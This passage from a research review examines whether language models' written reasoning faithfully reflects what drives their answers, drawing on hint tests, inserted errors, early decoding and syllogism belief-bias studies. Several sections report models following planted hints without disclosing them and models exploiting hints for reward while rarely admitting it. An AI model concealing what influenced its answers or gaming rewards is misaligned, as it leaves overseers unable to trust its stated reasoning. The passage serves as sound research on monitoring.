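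A few experiments apply a test to a type of task it isn't usually used on. Lanham and colleagues ran truncation tests on science questions as well as algebra. Cornish and Rogers ran a cue test on logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned their misleading developer's note far more often than it disclosed the hints Anthropic used with knowledge questions, but the hints and the way of counting also differed.

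Editing the reasoning might also have different effects on different tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that deleting or paraphrasing a step can leave text the model would never have written, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. A proof with a missing line may look broken, whereas a paragraph about a silent friend may read well without one of its sentences. If so, the tests would show that answers depend more on the reasoning in formal tasks, but for a reason unrelated to how models normally reason. Barez and colleagues list the relationship between task and faithfulness as an open problem. They note that measuring it would take considerable resources, because researchers would need to test many chains of thought for every task.

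Some differences between tasks concern how well models understand the task rather than how faithfully they describe their own reasoning. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared two engineering tasks. When models chose settings for a compiler, they often improved the program but gave wrong explanations of why. When they chose settings for training a machine-learning model, their explanations were more often right but their choices more often failed. He attributes the difference to how much of each process the models could observe. A model that is wrong about how a compiler works can still describe its own reasoning faithfully.

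### Similar behaviour from different processes

Even if better measurements confirmed that faithfulness varies with the task in both people and models, the causes could differ. Barez and colleagues call the human parallels "cautionary analogies" and say they don't claim that models think like people. They have become more reserved about the comparison. In the opening figure of their 2025 version, they described failures in chains of thought as mirroring human bias, and they promised a dedicated section on cognitive science. In the 2026 version, they put this material in an appendix.

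Barez and colleagues draw one of their analogies from patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. When the hemisphere without language started an action, the other would explain it fluently, despite having no access to the real cause. Barez and colleagues speculate that a model's chain of thought may likewise turn many parallel computations into one neat story. But the surgery explains why the patients' speaking hemisphere lacked the information. A model can also describe its own workings wrongly, as Claude did when explaining how it added 36 and 59, but researchers haven't traced that to a similar break.

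The timing of the explanation also differs. A person in a psychology experiment often explains an answer after giving it, so a mistaken explanation may be a failure of memory and can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input. If the model wrongly writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, the mistake can carry through to the final answer. This objection applies only to some comparisons, because people can also reason on paper before answering, and models can also explain their answers afterwards.

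A model's answer may also be independent of its written steps for reasons that have little to do with rationalisation. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that transformers can reach the same result by several internal routes at once. A model asked for the square root of 144 might simultaneously retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 = 144, calculate the root and match the problem to a familiar exercise. If an experimenter deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12", another route can still supply the 12. The model then scores low on dependence even though rationalisation played no part. Much of this evidence comes from small models, however, and may not fully apply to larger ones.

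Another objection to the intuition account is that researchers don't know of any separate parts of a language model that match the two types of thinking. A transformer uses the same layers whether it answers at once or writes a long chain of thought first. Barez and colleagues find no clear architectural division between intuitive and logical processing, though models do behave differently in the two cases.

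Researchers also dispute whether the two types exist in people. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, a review of parallels between these fields, says it is premature to consider the debate settled in favour of two processes. Rotello and Heit criticise some of the brain evidence. Researchers had found that people are less accurate when belief and logic conflict, and that part of the right prefrontal cortex is more active on those problems. They interpreted this as logical thinking (System 2) overriding belief (System 1).

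In the experiment in the table, people were right 77% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 54% when they conflicted. But Rotello and Heit show algebraically that such a gap must appear whenever people say "valid" more often to believable conclusions. They found a similar gap, 74% against 44%, in an experiment with abstract arguments that nobody could have had beliefs about. The experimenters had told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were, which changed how readily people said "valid".

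De Neys's memory experiment holds up better against this criticism, because remembering the dots lowered accuracy only on conflict problems. If remembering them had only made people more likely to answer according to belief, accuracy on the other problems should have risen, unless people were already getting nearly all of them right.

Someone who holds the intuition account could also drop the claim that there are two systems. The account requires only an early answer and later reasons that mostly defend it, and a single process could produce both. A model that strongly favours an answer before writing anything, and then writes an argument for it, would fit that description whatever its architecture. This version is easier to defend, but it no longer explains why the early answer should prevail more often on some tasks than on others.

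### A result that would count against the sceptic

The view that the patterns have no common cause would be hard to defend if people and models took the same kind of test on the same tasks and their faithfulness rose and fell on the same ones. The cue test is the most practical choice, since truncation tests don't work on people. People and models would both write down their reasons before answering, and the same judges would read those reasons without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

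People might remember a question if they saw it twice, so the experimenters would have to give the hint to one group and not to another. Suppose 20% of people choose a certain wrong answer without the hint and 50% choose it with the hint. The hint has then changed the answers of about 30 people in every 100. If only 10 in every 100 choose that answer and mention the hint, at most a third of the people whose answers changed have disclosed it. The experimenters could calculate the rate for models in the same way.

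The tasks would have to vary believability, length and checkability separately, and be about equally hard for people and models. If both disclosed less whenever the hint supported something believable, regardless of task length, that would favour the intuition account. If people disclosed least on believable arguments and models disclosed least on recall questions, the sceptic would probably be right. The comparison would need more than a handful of tasks, because two unrelated rankings of three tasks match by chance one time in six.

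Models learn from human writing, so a match could arise because they imitate human explanations and leave out the same influences that people do. Researchers could test this by interfering with the reasoning itself, making people remember a pattern of dots while they reason and limiting how much the models can write. If disclosure then changed on the same tasks for both, imitation would be a less convincing explanation.

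## Does faithfulness follow the kind of task or its difficulty?

Tasks of the same kind can differ in difficulty. Solving a page of algebra is much harder than adding 36 and 59, though both are formal tasks, and more people can recall the capital of France than the capital of Burkina Faso. If the kind of task determines how faithful stated reasoning is, the reasoning given for easy and hard sums should be about equally faithful. If difficulty determines it, faithfulness on hard recall questions should be closer to faithfulness on hard sums than on easy recall questions. Researchers haven't yet compared people and models on matched tasks, but they have tested models on enough tasks to begin to separate these two possibilities.

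### Addition problems of varying difficulty

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's dependence on its written reasoning varied widely between tasks. Writing out its reasoning changed their main model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Algebra was more formal than the science questions and also harder for the model, so either the kind of task or its difficulty could explain the difference.

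They then tried addition problems, each with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. The reasoning changed a given model's answer less often on easier sums, and on the same sums it changed larger models' answers less often than smaller models' answers. These problems were all the same kind of task and equally formal, so the differences must have come from how hard each sum was for each model.

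Two results don't fit the necessity account so well. On the logic questions, written reasoning barely raised accuracy, from 42% to 43%, but answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other task except algebra. On a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, yet answers depended on it more than they did on four tasks where it helped. A model may therefore depend on its written reasoning because it is uncertain about the answer, even when the reasoning doesn't help compute it.

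### Errors in easy and hard questions

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, by Renee Jia and Di Mu, provides the most detailed evidence on difficulty. Jia and Mu ran inserted-error tests on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, using questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult tasks ranging from Boolean logic to spotting sarcasm). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.

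The share of answers that followed the error rose with difficulty, from 3.9% on GSM8K to 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. But the GSM8K errors were changed calculations, while those in the other sets were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore also put false statements into GSM8K and changed numbers in some harder problems. The table compares GSM8K with the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

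| Type of error | Followed on GSM8K | Followed on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed calculation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The 6.5% and the 64.5% aren't directly comparable, because both the problems and the errors changed. The fair comparisons are within each row, and both rows show a rise. Every problem in the table is arithmetic, so the kind of task can't explain the rise. The size of the error can't explain it either, because the model followed the error 68.1% of the time when the experimenters only added one to a number in the hard problems.

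The second column also suggests that the model was working out its answers to hard arithmetic from the written numbers. It usually resisted a statement that the answer was something else, but when a number was changed, it usually used the new number in its next calculation.

In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. But they measured difficulty by ranking four groups of questions, from GSM8K at the bottom to multistep arithmetic at the top, so the 98.8% could partly reflect other differences between those groups.

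They consider the comparison between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence. The questions all have four options, and the experimenters used the same five kinds of false statement throughout. The table shows some of the subjects.

| MMLU subject | Gemma's accuracy | Errors followed |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 7.5% |
| High-school geography | 90% | 9.8% |
| Clinical knowledge | 75% | 18.4% |
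| High-school physics | 67% | 35.2% |
| Formal logic | 48% | 40.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 38% | 49.5% |
| College mathematics | 36% | 52.2% |
| Global facts | Not reported | 53.7% |

Difficulty for the model predicts these figures much better than whether the subject is formal. The formal subjects in this table seem to produce more dependence, but school arithmetic is also formal, and the model followed only 6.5% of false statements there, fewer than in any subject in the table. Recall questions also vary widely, from geography near the top of the table to global facts at the bottom.

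### How far the difficulty result extends

Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on MMLU than Gemma did, with an accuracy of 40.8%, and it followed 62.8% of the errors there, compared with 12.4% on GSM8K. The pattern therefore holds for a second model, though both are small and neither is a reasoning model.

A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fits less well. It got only 38.5% of the GSM8K questions right but followed just 5.1% of the errors, and on MMLU it followed 2.7%. Jia and Mu suggest that training had taught it to check its work. But they put the errors into the numbered steps that the model wrote after it had finished thinking, so a simpler possibility is that it had already worked out the answer in the earlier text.

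The results for BIG-Bench Hard are also less reliable than the rest. Two people labelled a sample of cases without seeing the software's labels. They agreed with the software on only 21 of the 35 BIG-Bench Hard cases it had labelled as following the error. The software had misread answers that were words or option letters. The multistep arithmetic answers are numbers, which it could compare directly. In a small random sample, the share of errors followed on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44% to 24% after correction, compared with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The order of the three sets stayed the same, but the gap between the two harder sets shrank.

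### Computing or taking a suggestion

"Global facts" is a recall subject, and remembering a fact takes few dependent steps. On the necessity account, answers to such questions shouldn't depend much on written reasoning, but the model followed 53.7% of the inserted errors. That figure comes from only 54 continuations, with up to 15 from any one question, so it could easily be too high. If it is roughly right, the inserted-error test may detect both a model's need for the damaged step in its calculation and its tendency to accept the written text when it is unsure.

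Other results support the second explanation for at least some cases. Across MMLU, Gemma followed 31.0% of confident assertions that a wrong option was correct, but only 8.5% of statements that contradicted a fact in the reasoning. Llama was even more suggestible. When the experimenters inserted a false answer into its school arithmetic, it treated this as its final answer and wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases.

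Experimenters could separate the two explanations by comparing errors that state an answer with errors that change only an intermediate result. If a model followed only the first kind on recall questions but both kinds on hard sums, that would show that it is suggestible on recall questions and needs its written reasoning on hard sums. For now, hard arithmetic is much better evidence for the necessity account than global facts are, even though the percentages are similar.

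### Needing to write without needing each sentence

The low figures for school arithmetic seem to conflict with its high necessity score, which was 68 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of about Gemma's size. It is hard to see why one model's answers would depend so much on written reasoning when nearly every error in that reasoning leaves another model's answers unchanged.

One test measures whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, and the other measures whether it needs a particular sentence. In an example from Jia and Mu, someone with five apples buys three more, and the experimenters change the three to a seven in the model's written reasoning. A model that ignores the change continues with a total of eight. It can reread the question, redo the easy sum and write down the correct result for later steps. So it may need to write even though it doesn't need the altered sentence. On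 a harder problem, the model might be unable to redo the altered step without writing.

This limits what the GSM8K result shows. Answers to easy formal questions depended least on any single step, but they could still have depended on the reasoning as a whole. Truncating the reasoning or replacing it with filler would test this more directly.

### When the answer becomes readable

Early decoding looks for differences between tasks without damaging the text. Boppana and colleagues compared MMLU with GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions.

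The gap measure compares how quickly the probe and the second model, which reads only the text, become more accurate as the reasoning goes on. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the whole chain, a gain of 0.10, and the second model's rises from 30% to 90%, a gain of 0.60, the gap is about 0.50. A large gap means the text mostly reveals an answer that the probe could already read from the reasoning model's activations. A gap near zero means the answer becomes clearer in the activations and in the text at about the same rate.

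For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was larger on MMLU for both models, but the two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe's confidence in its answer had been above 90% from the start. But on a question about Python code, the probe's prediction changed around the point where a difference between two versions of the language came up in the text.

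Both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, but MMLU relies more on recall, so they differ in kind as well as difficulty. Boppana and colleagues partly separated the two by giving the same MMLU questions to smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The final answer was less readable at the start in smaller models, and in the smallest it could be read only with near-chance accuracy. The middle three sizes looked much alike, and the smaller models also differed from R1 in their training. Still, the result suggests that when an answer becomes readable depends partly on how hard the question is for the model, not just on its subject.

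Even on MMLU, R1's text reflected something about its confidence, though the model often didn't state its answer early. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These responses had less than half as many signs of reconsideration or sudden insight per step as the others.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares task types directly. It uses two methods of turning a model's internal states into words to look for the correct answer in Gemma-3-4B before the model has written any reasoning. The table shows how often the correct answer was the top word somewhere in the model, for questions the model went on to answer correctly. The ranges give the results of the two methods.

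| Task | Answer readable before the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89–92% |
| Combining two facts | 39–43% |
| Deductions and tracking changes in a story | 53–63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5–7% |

In the first three rows, a plausible wrong answer was the top word at most 5% of the time, so the methods were not just finding words of the right type. Recall stands out, but the two formal tasks in the last two rows differ widely, so knowing that a task is formal would not have been enough to predict whether its answer would be readable early. Zahedi and colleagues didn't vary difficulty within each task, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from difficulty.

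A model may not use an answer that can be read from its internal states, as Han and colleagues' probe experiments also suggest. In a separate experiment on two-step questions, Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and could read "Texas" from the model's internal states at two places in the question. Replacing it with "California" at the word "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento, but the same replacement at the end of the question didn't. Zahedi and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on the answers in the table.

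### The same tasks with different models

The task alone doesn't determine how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning, because models differ on the same questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested models on commonsense questions, short mysteries, law-school entrance questions and graduate-level science, comparing each model's answer before reasoning with its answer afterwards. Models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers 65% of the time on average, compared with 25% for models trained to follow instructions and 24% for full reasoning models.

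The models trained on R1's reasoning were also less certain at the start, and their confidence often rose sharply only at the last step. They may have been unusually bad at answering immediately because their training had taught them to reason first, so even an everyday question could be hard for them without written reasoning. The instruction-following models' confidence mostly stayed steady on easier tasks but changed more on the science questions. So the difficulty of a task mattered within each model, but it depended partly on how the model was trained.

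A high rate of changed answers is evidence of dependence but not of disclosure. In the same paper's cue tests, dependence and disclosure diverged.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and scored each model by the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. On GSM8K, the two models they call DeepSeek-R1, which are 32- and 70-billion-parameter models trained on R1's outputs, scored 91.3% and 92.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.8% on GSM8K and below 15% on all six tasks, including sentiment, medical questions and commonsense.

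These differences look too large for the kind of task to explain, but some of the scores are doubtful. An early version of the scoring software misread Claude's answers on the task of sorting news stories by topic, and correcting this cut Claude's score from 73% to 3.5%. When the experimenters gave OpenAI's o4-mini a film review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict of "positive" or "negative" only 1.6% of the time, though guessing would have matched about half the time. The software probably often found no usable answer and counted this as a change. The same fault could have inflated the scores of the R1 models.

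A smaller experiment in the same paper compares each model's scores across tasks. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial film reviews with either one clue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude's score rose from 3% on the simple reviews to 35% on the mixed ones, and two other models' scores rose too. On artificial arithmetic problems with several operations, Claude scored 7%. So its informal judgements about mixed evidence depended more on individual sentences than its formal arithmetic did. This may again reflect uncertainty, since removing one clue from a finely balanced review can change the verdict.

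### Harder questions with less disclosure

So far, harder questions have mostly produced more dependence. In Anthropic's 2025 cue tests, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU questions. Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so short reasoning doesn't explain why the models left the hints out.

According to *Lie to Me*, more training on tasks with checkable answers improved disclosure only slightly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to gain rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

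These findings seem to contradict the idea that hard tasks make reasoning visible, but a hard question is different from an influence that is hard to use, like the one in the company valuation. A harder question can even make a hint more useful, because the model can copy the answer and skip work that it would otherwise have written out.

An example from Zaman and Srivastava shows how a simple hint can also affect an answer through the stated steps. A model was asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that the mercury's high viscosity would resist the coin, and answered no. With a hint from a "professor", it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes without mentioning the professor. The new steps supported the new answer, so they could have affected it, but they didn't show why the reasoning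 had changed.

This distinction explains why disclosure need not rise with a question's difficulty, but not why it should fall. One possibility is that a wrong hint on an easy question contradicts an answer the model already has, which gives the model a reason to comment. On a hard question, the model may have no clear answer for the hint to contradict. This would fit the earlier finding that models mention wrong hints more often than correct ones, but the MMLU and GPQA results don't test it.

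### Hints that have to be decoded

If disclosure of an influence depends on how much effort the influence takes to use, disclosure should change when the hints get harder to use but the questions stay the same. Dhoot tested this on GPQA questions, repeating an experiment by Emmons and colleagues. For each of 11 models, he chose 60 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This made the model less likely to pick the hinted answer just because it couldn't solve the question.

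A model had to decode a complex hint before using it, for instance by adding up letters that stood for numbers. Models followed a hint without disclosing it much less often when it was complex than when it was simple, and when they did follow a complex hint, they usually wrote out the decoding. The questions were equally hard in both conditions, which supports the idea that disclosure depends on how hard the influence is to use.

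The prediction can also be tested by comparing complex hints with each other. Dhoot used five types of complex hint, each at three levels of difficulty. His low concealment rates show that models mostly disclosed even the hints they could decode silently, which need alone would not explain.

The necessity scores for decoding these hints depended more on the model than on the intended difficulty. One hint gave the answer as the remainder when 4,657 × 3,286 is divided by 4, with 0 standing for A, 1 for B and so on. Only the last two digits of each number matter, so the long multiplication is unnecessary. Dividing 57 by 4 leaves 1 and dividing 86 by 4 leaves 2, so the remainder is 1 × 2 = 2, or C. Longer numbers don't make this shortcut any harder. That may be why silent accuracy hardly changed between the three difficulty levels, and it is a good reason to measure necessity for each model instead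 of judging it from how hard a problem looks.

At least two things could explain why models disclosed hints they could have decoded silently. The models may habitually write out calculations, as Dhoot suggests. The scoring may also have made them look more transparent about complex hints. The judge required the reasoning to credit a simple hint for the answer, but for a complex hint it only checked that the decoding appeared in the text. A model could therefore write out the calculation without saying why it had trusted the result, and still be scored as transparent.

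Low use of complex hints also doesn't prove that models couldn't have used them secretly. Nearly every model could decode nearly every hint when allowed to write out its reasoning, so the models may have preferred to answer the original question. The experiment is good evidence that hints needing computation are harder to use secretly, but much weaker evidence that models will conceal an influence whenever they can use it without written reasoning.

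Following hints more often also doesn't mean that a model conceals them more often. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but concealed the ones it followed at only an average rate. GPT-5.5 followed them less often but concealed them most often. Comparing tasks only by the share of hinted answers would miss this difference.

The table lists the main comparisons. The results measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

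| Study | Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Addition with 2 to 16 numbers | Answers with and without reasoning | Less dependence on easier sums and in larger models |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | School arithmetic, exam questions, BIG-Bench Hard | Inserted errors | Gemma followed 3.9%, 22.3% and 40.9% |
| Boppana and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA Diamond | Early decoding | R1's gap was 0.417 and 0.012 |
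| Zahedi and colleagues | Recall and ordering puzzles | Reading the answer before the reasoning | 89–92% readable for recall, 5–7% for ordering |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Commonsense, law-school and science questions | Answers before and after reasoning | 65%, 25% and 24% changed, depending on the type of model |
| Basu and Chakraborty | School arithmetic | Removing one sentence | 91–93% for the R1-trained models, 4.8% for Claude Opus, with doubts about the scoring |
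| Anthropic | MMLU and GPQA | Simple hints | Less disclosure on the harder questions |
| Dhoot | GPQA | Simple and complex hints | Undisclosed following up to 38 points above chance for simple hints, 5 for complex ones |

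## Does prior belief distort models' stated reasoning as it distorts people's judgement?

Experimenters add the hints in a cue test, but a model already has prior beliefs from training, such as that roses are flowers and that whales don't walk. "Belief" here only means that the model treats a statement as true. A model doesn't need to decode its beliefs, so they are the kind of influence that models often follow without mentioning. The intuition account predicts that beliefs will distort both a model's answers and the reasons it gives. Researchers have tested the effect on answers much more thoroughly than the effect on reasons.

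### Belief bias in models' answers

Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models syllogisms and Wason's selection task, and found that both did better when the content supported the logic. Eisape and colleagues (2024) found that the larger of Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now old, were more logical than people on syllogisms but made some of the same systematic errors.

For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms from nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world and half had false ones. The researchers asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters whether each argument was valid, once with a one-word answer and once with written reasoning. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, one of the ten, accepted each kind of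 argument as valid.

| Argument | At once | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | 32.5% | 13.3% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2.0% | 0.0% |

When the model answered immediately, a believable conclusion raised its acceptance of valid arguments by 39 points and of invalid ones by 31. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two increases, about 35 points, the content effect. The effect fell to about 9.5 points with written reasoning. Across the ten models, it ranged from 6 to 42 points with immediate answers and from −1 to 15 with written reasoning.

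The averages hide a difference between people and the models. In the 1983 experiments, belief affected people more on invalid arguments. When the models answered immediately, belief affected nine of the ten more on valid arguments, and the tenth about equally on both. The most biased model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted only 29% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. So people typically erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while these models typically erred by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason differently from people. A model that is strict about saying "valid" will accept few invalid arguments, whether or not their conclusions are believable, so belief can mainly affect its answers to valid ones.

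### How models represent "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They subtracted average activations, as in the yes-or-no probe, to find a direction in each model's internal state that points from "invalid" to "valid". They found a second direction, from "false" to "true", by asking the model about single statements such as "some dogs are canines".

The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models studied most closely, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two control concepts, one of them harmlessness, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activations at some of the later layers changed many of its judgements about validity. Adding the "valid" direction changed its judgements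 about truth, which loosely resembles Handley's finding that logic interferes when people try to judge only whether a conclusion is believable.

Models and prompts with more similar directions tended to show more belief bias. But written reasoning reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity. Belief may therefore have influenced the verdict as much as before but been outweighed by the written steps. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured activations just before the verdict but not during the reasoning.

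Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse the two concepts because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. If so, a model could acquire belief bias from the statistics of that text, without anything like separate fast and slow systems. That would support the sceptic's view, although people might also learn the association from the arguments they hear.

### Whether recent reasoning models still show the bias

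In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The four best models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) got at least 99% right and had gaps of less than 2 points. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 28.0 points for a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

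The large gaps are unreliable measures of belief bias. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues scored the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" arguments were invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones were valid. A model that always answered "incorrect" would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, an apparent bias of 52 points even though belief had no influence. The Qwen reasoning model rejected 57% of valid arguments and nearly all invalid ones, which alone would produce a gap of about 30 points. The small gaps are more informative, since a model that gets nearly everything right can't be very biased.

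One 2026 task at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form and ignore their content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková et al., 2026) compared the English entries with simulated unbiased systems that made random mistakes. Only four entries showed significantly more bias than the simulations. The test set had just 191 syllogisms, so even an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance.

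However, some teams designed their systems to avoid the bias. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) extracted the form of each argument and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, which earned a perfect score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real words, and it reached 96.3% accuracy. These results show that engineers can remove most of the bias, but they don't show that ordinary models are free of it.

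Kartáč and colleagues also asked a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters to judge validity by itself. It got 84% right, with a content effect of 14.7 points. When they gave it the arguments in logical notation, the effect was 20.2 points, but the notation still contained words such as "computer" that indicated what the argument was about. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a content effect of only 0.3 points for a Qwen3 model of the same size with written reasoning. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the competition's measure also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Its syllogisms also had more varied wording, and some of the data that Kartáč and colleagues used had incorrect labels.

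The strongest models of 2025 show almost no belief bias on ordinary syllogisms, though small reasoning models may sometimes show it. These syllogisms are now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *DERELAB* (2026) used harder problems, in which a model has to revise a conclusion when new information contradicts it. It reports confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. GPT-5.1 showed the bias strongly on rules with exceptions, and extended thinking reduced it in Qwen3-32B.

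### How a prior answer affects the reasoning

Written reasoning helps some models more than others. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) scored models by multiplying their accuracy on syllogisms by one minus their belief bias. With written reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 50.8 to 81.7, but Mistral-7B only from 30.2 to 34.3. When Mistral wrote out its steps and still gave a biased verdict, either the steps supported that verdict or they failed to change it. Maraia and colleagues say that written steps often repeat the intuitions behind the biased answers, but their scores are based only on the verdicts, so they don't show which happened.

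Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied the two possibilities separately, using Mistral-7B and two other small models. They used multiple-choice questions and proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the probability that the model gave each option before any reasoning, and treated this as its belief.
2. They measured the strength of the belief by how concentrated those probabilities were.
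3. They had the model write its reasoning, and four other models voted on which option that reasoning supported.
4. They checked whether the model's final answer matched that option.

Their measure of concentration is *entropy*, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

If a model gives each of five options a probability of 0.2, the entropy is 1 and the model has no preference. If it gives one option 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.14, which counts as a strong belief.

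The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. When its belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, with more arguments for the option it favoured and fewer against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer it had preferred at the start. When the model started out confident in a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too.

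Belief also affected how the model used its written reasoning. The final answer depended more on how relevant, explicit and complete that reasoning was when the belief was weak than when it was strong.

These findings are correlations, but Wan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave one model's reasoning to a second model, which had to use it to answer. They selected questions where the reasoning contradicted the second model's belief. Across two datasets and two pairings of models, the second model followed the reasoning 38–51% of the time when its belief was strong and 57–83% when it was weak. This is fairly direct evidence that strong beliefs make answers depend less on the reasoning text.

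### Results by dataset

Wan and colleagues ranked their datasets by how much room each left for confirmation bias, from everyday and social questions (most) to algebra (least). They expected written reasoning to help least where there was most room for bias. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each model wrote out its reasoning.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
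|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −2.1 | +3.7 | +14.3 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | +0.2 | +6.7 | +10.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | −0.8 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| StrategyQA (questions combining several facts) | +3.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | +7.4 | +5.7 | +2.6 |
| AQuA (algebra) | +12.6 | +18.9 | +28.4 |

Only Mistral's results roughly follow the ranking. Mistral also had the strongest beliefs on almost every dataset, and Wan and colleagues use this to explain why the other two models benefited more on everyday questions.

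The large gains on algebra don't favour the intuition account over the necessity account. The models got only 22–29% of the algebra questions right without written reasoning, so they probably couldn't do most of them without it. The two versions of StrategyQA make a better comparison because the questions are the same. One version supplies the facts, so a model has less to recall and fewer chances to recall only the facts that suit its first answer. When the facts were supplied, written reasoning helped two of the three models more but helped OLMo2-7B slightly less.

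### Strong beliefs and weak beliefs

The intuition account predicts that reasoning will be least faithful where prior answers are strongest. Wan and colleagues found that when models had strong beliefs, they usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. But "unfaithful" reasoning, which supports one option while the model chooses another, was more common when beliefs were weak.

This is compatible with the experiment on borrowed reasoning, in which models with strong beliefs were the ones that ignored the text, because that experiment used only questions where the text contradicted the model's belief. When a model with a strong belief writes its own reasoning, the text usually supports that belief, so there is seldom a contradiction to ignore. A model that is certain people play the guitar to make music will probably write a paragraph about music and then choose "making music".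 The paragraph and the answer match, but the model would have chosen the same answer without the paragraph. An unsure model might argue for "making music" and then choose "singing".

A reader could spot the mismatch in the second case but would see nothing wrong in the first. So checking whether the reasoning and answer are consistent would miss the cases that the intuition account is mainly about. Strong beliefs appear to reduce dependence, as the account predicts. Wan and colleagues didn't measure disclosure, which here means whether the reasoning stated that the model had favoured an answer from the start. Their models were also small and wrote only one short chain of thought, whereas reasoning models often reconsider.

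### Saying yes or no to both questions

If a model reaches its answers by reasoning, it shouldn't answer both that X is bigger than Y and that Y is bigger than X. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for such contradictions in answers to 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as the location of rivers and the release dates of films. The researchers put each question to a model ten times, in separate conversations and without hints, and asked it to think step by step.

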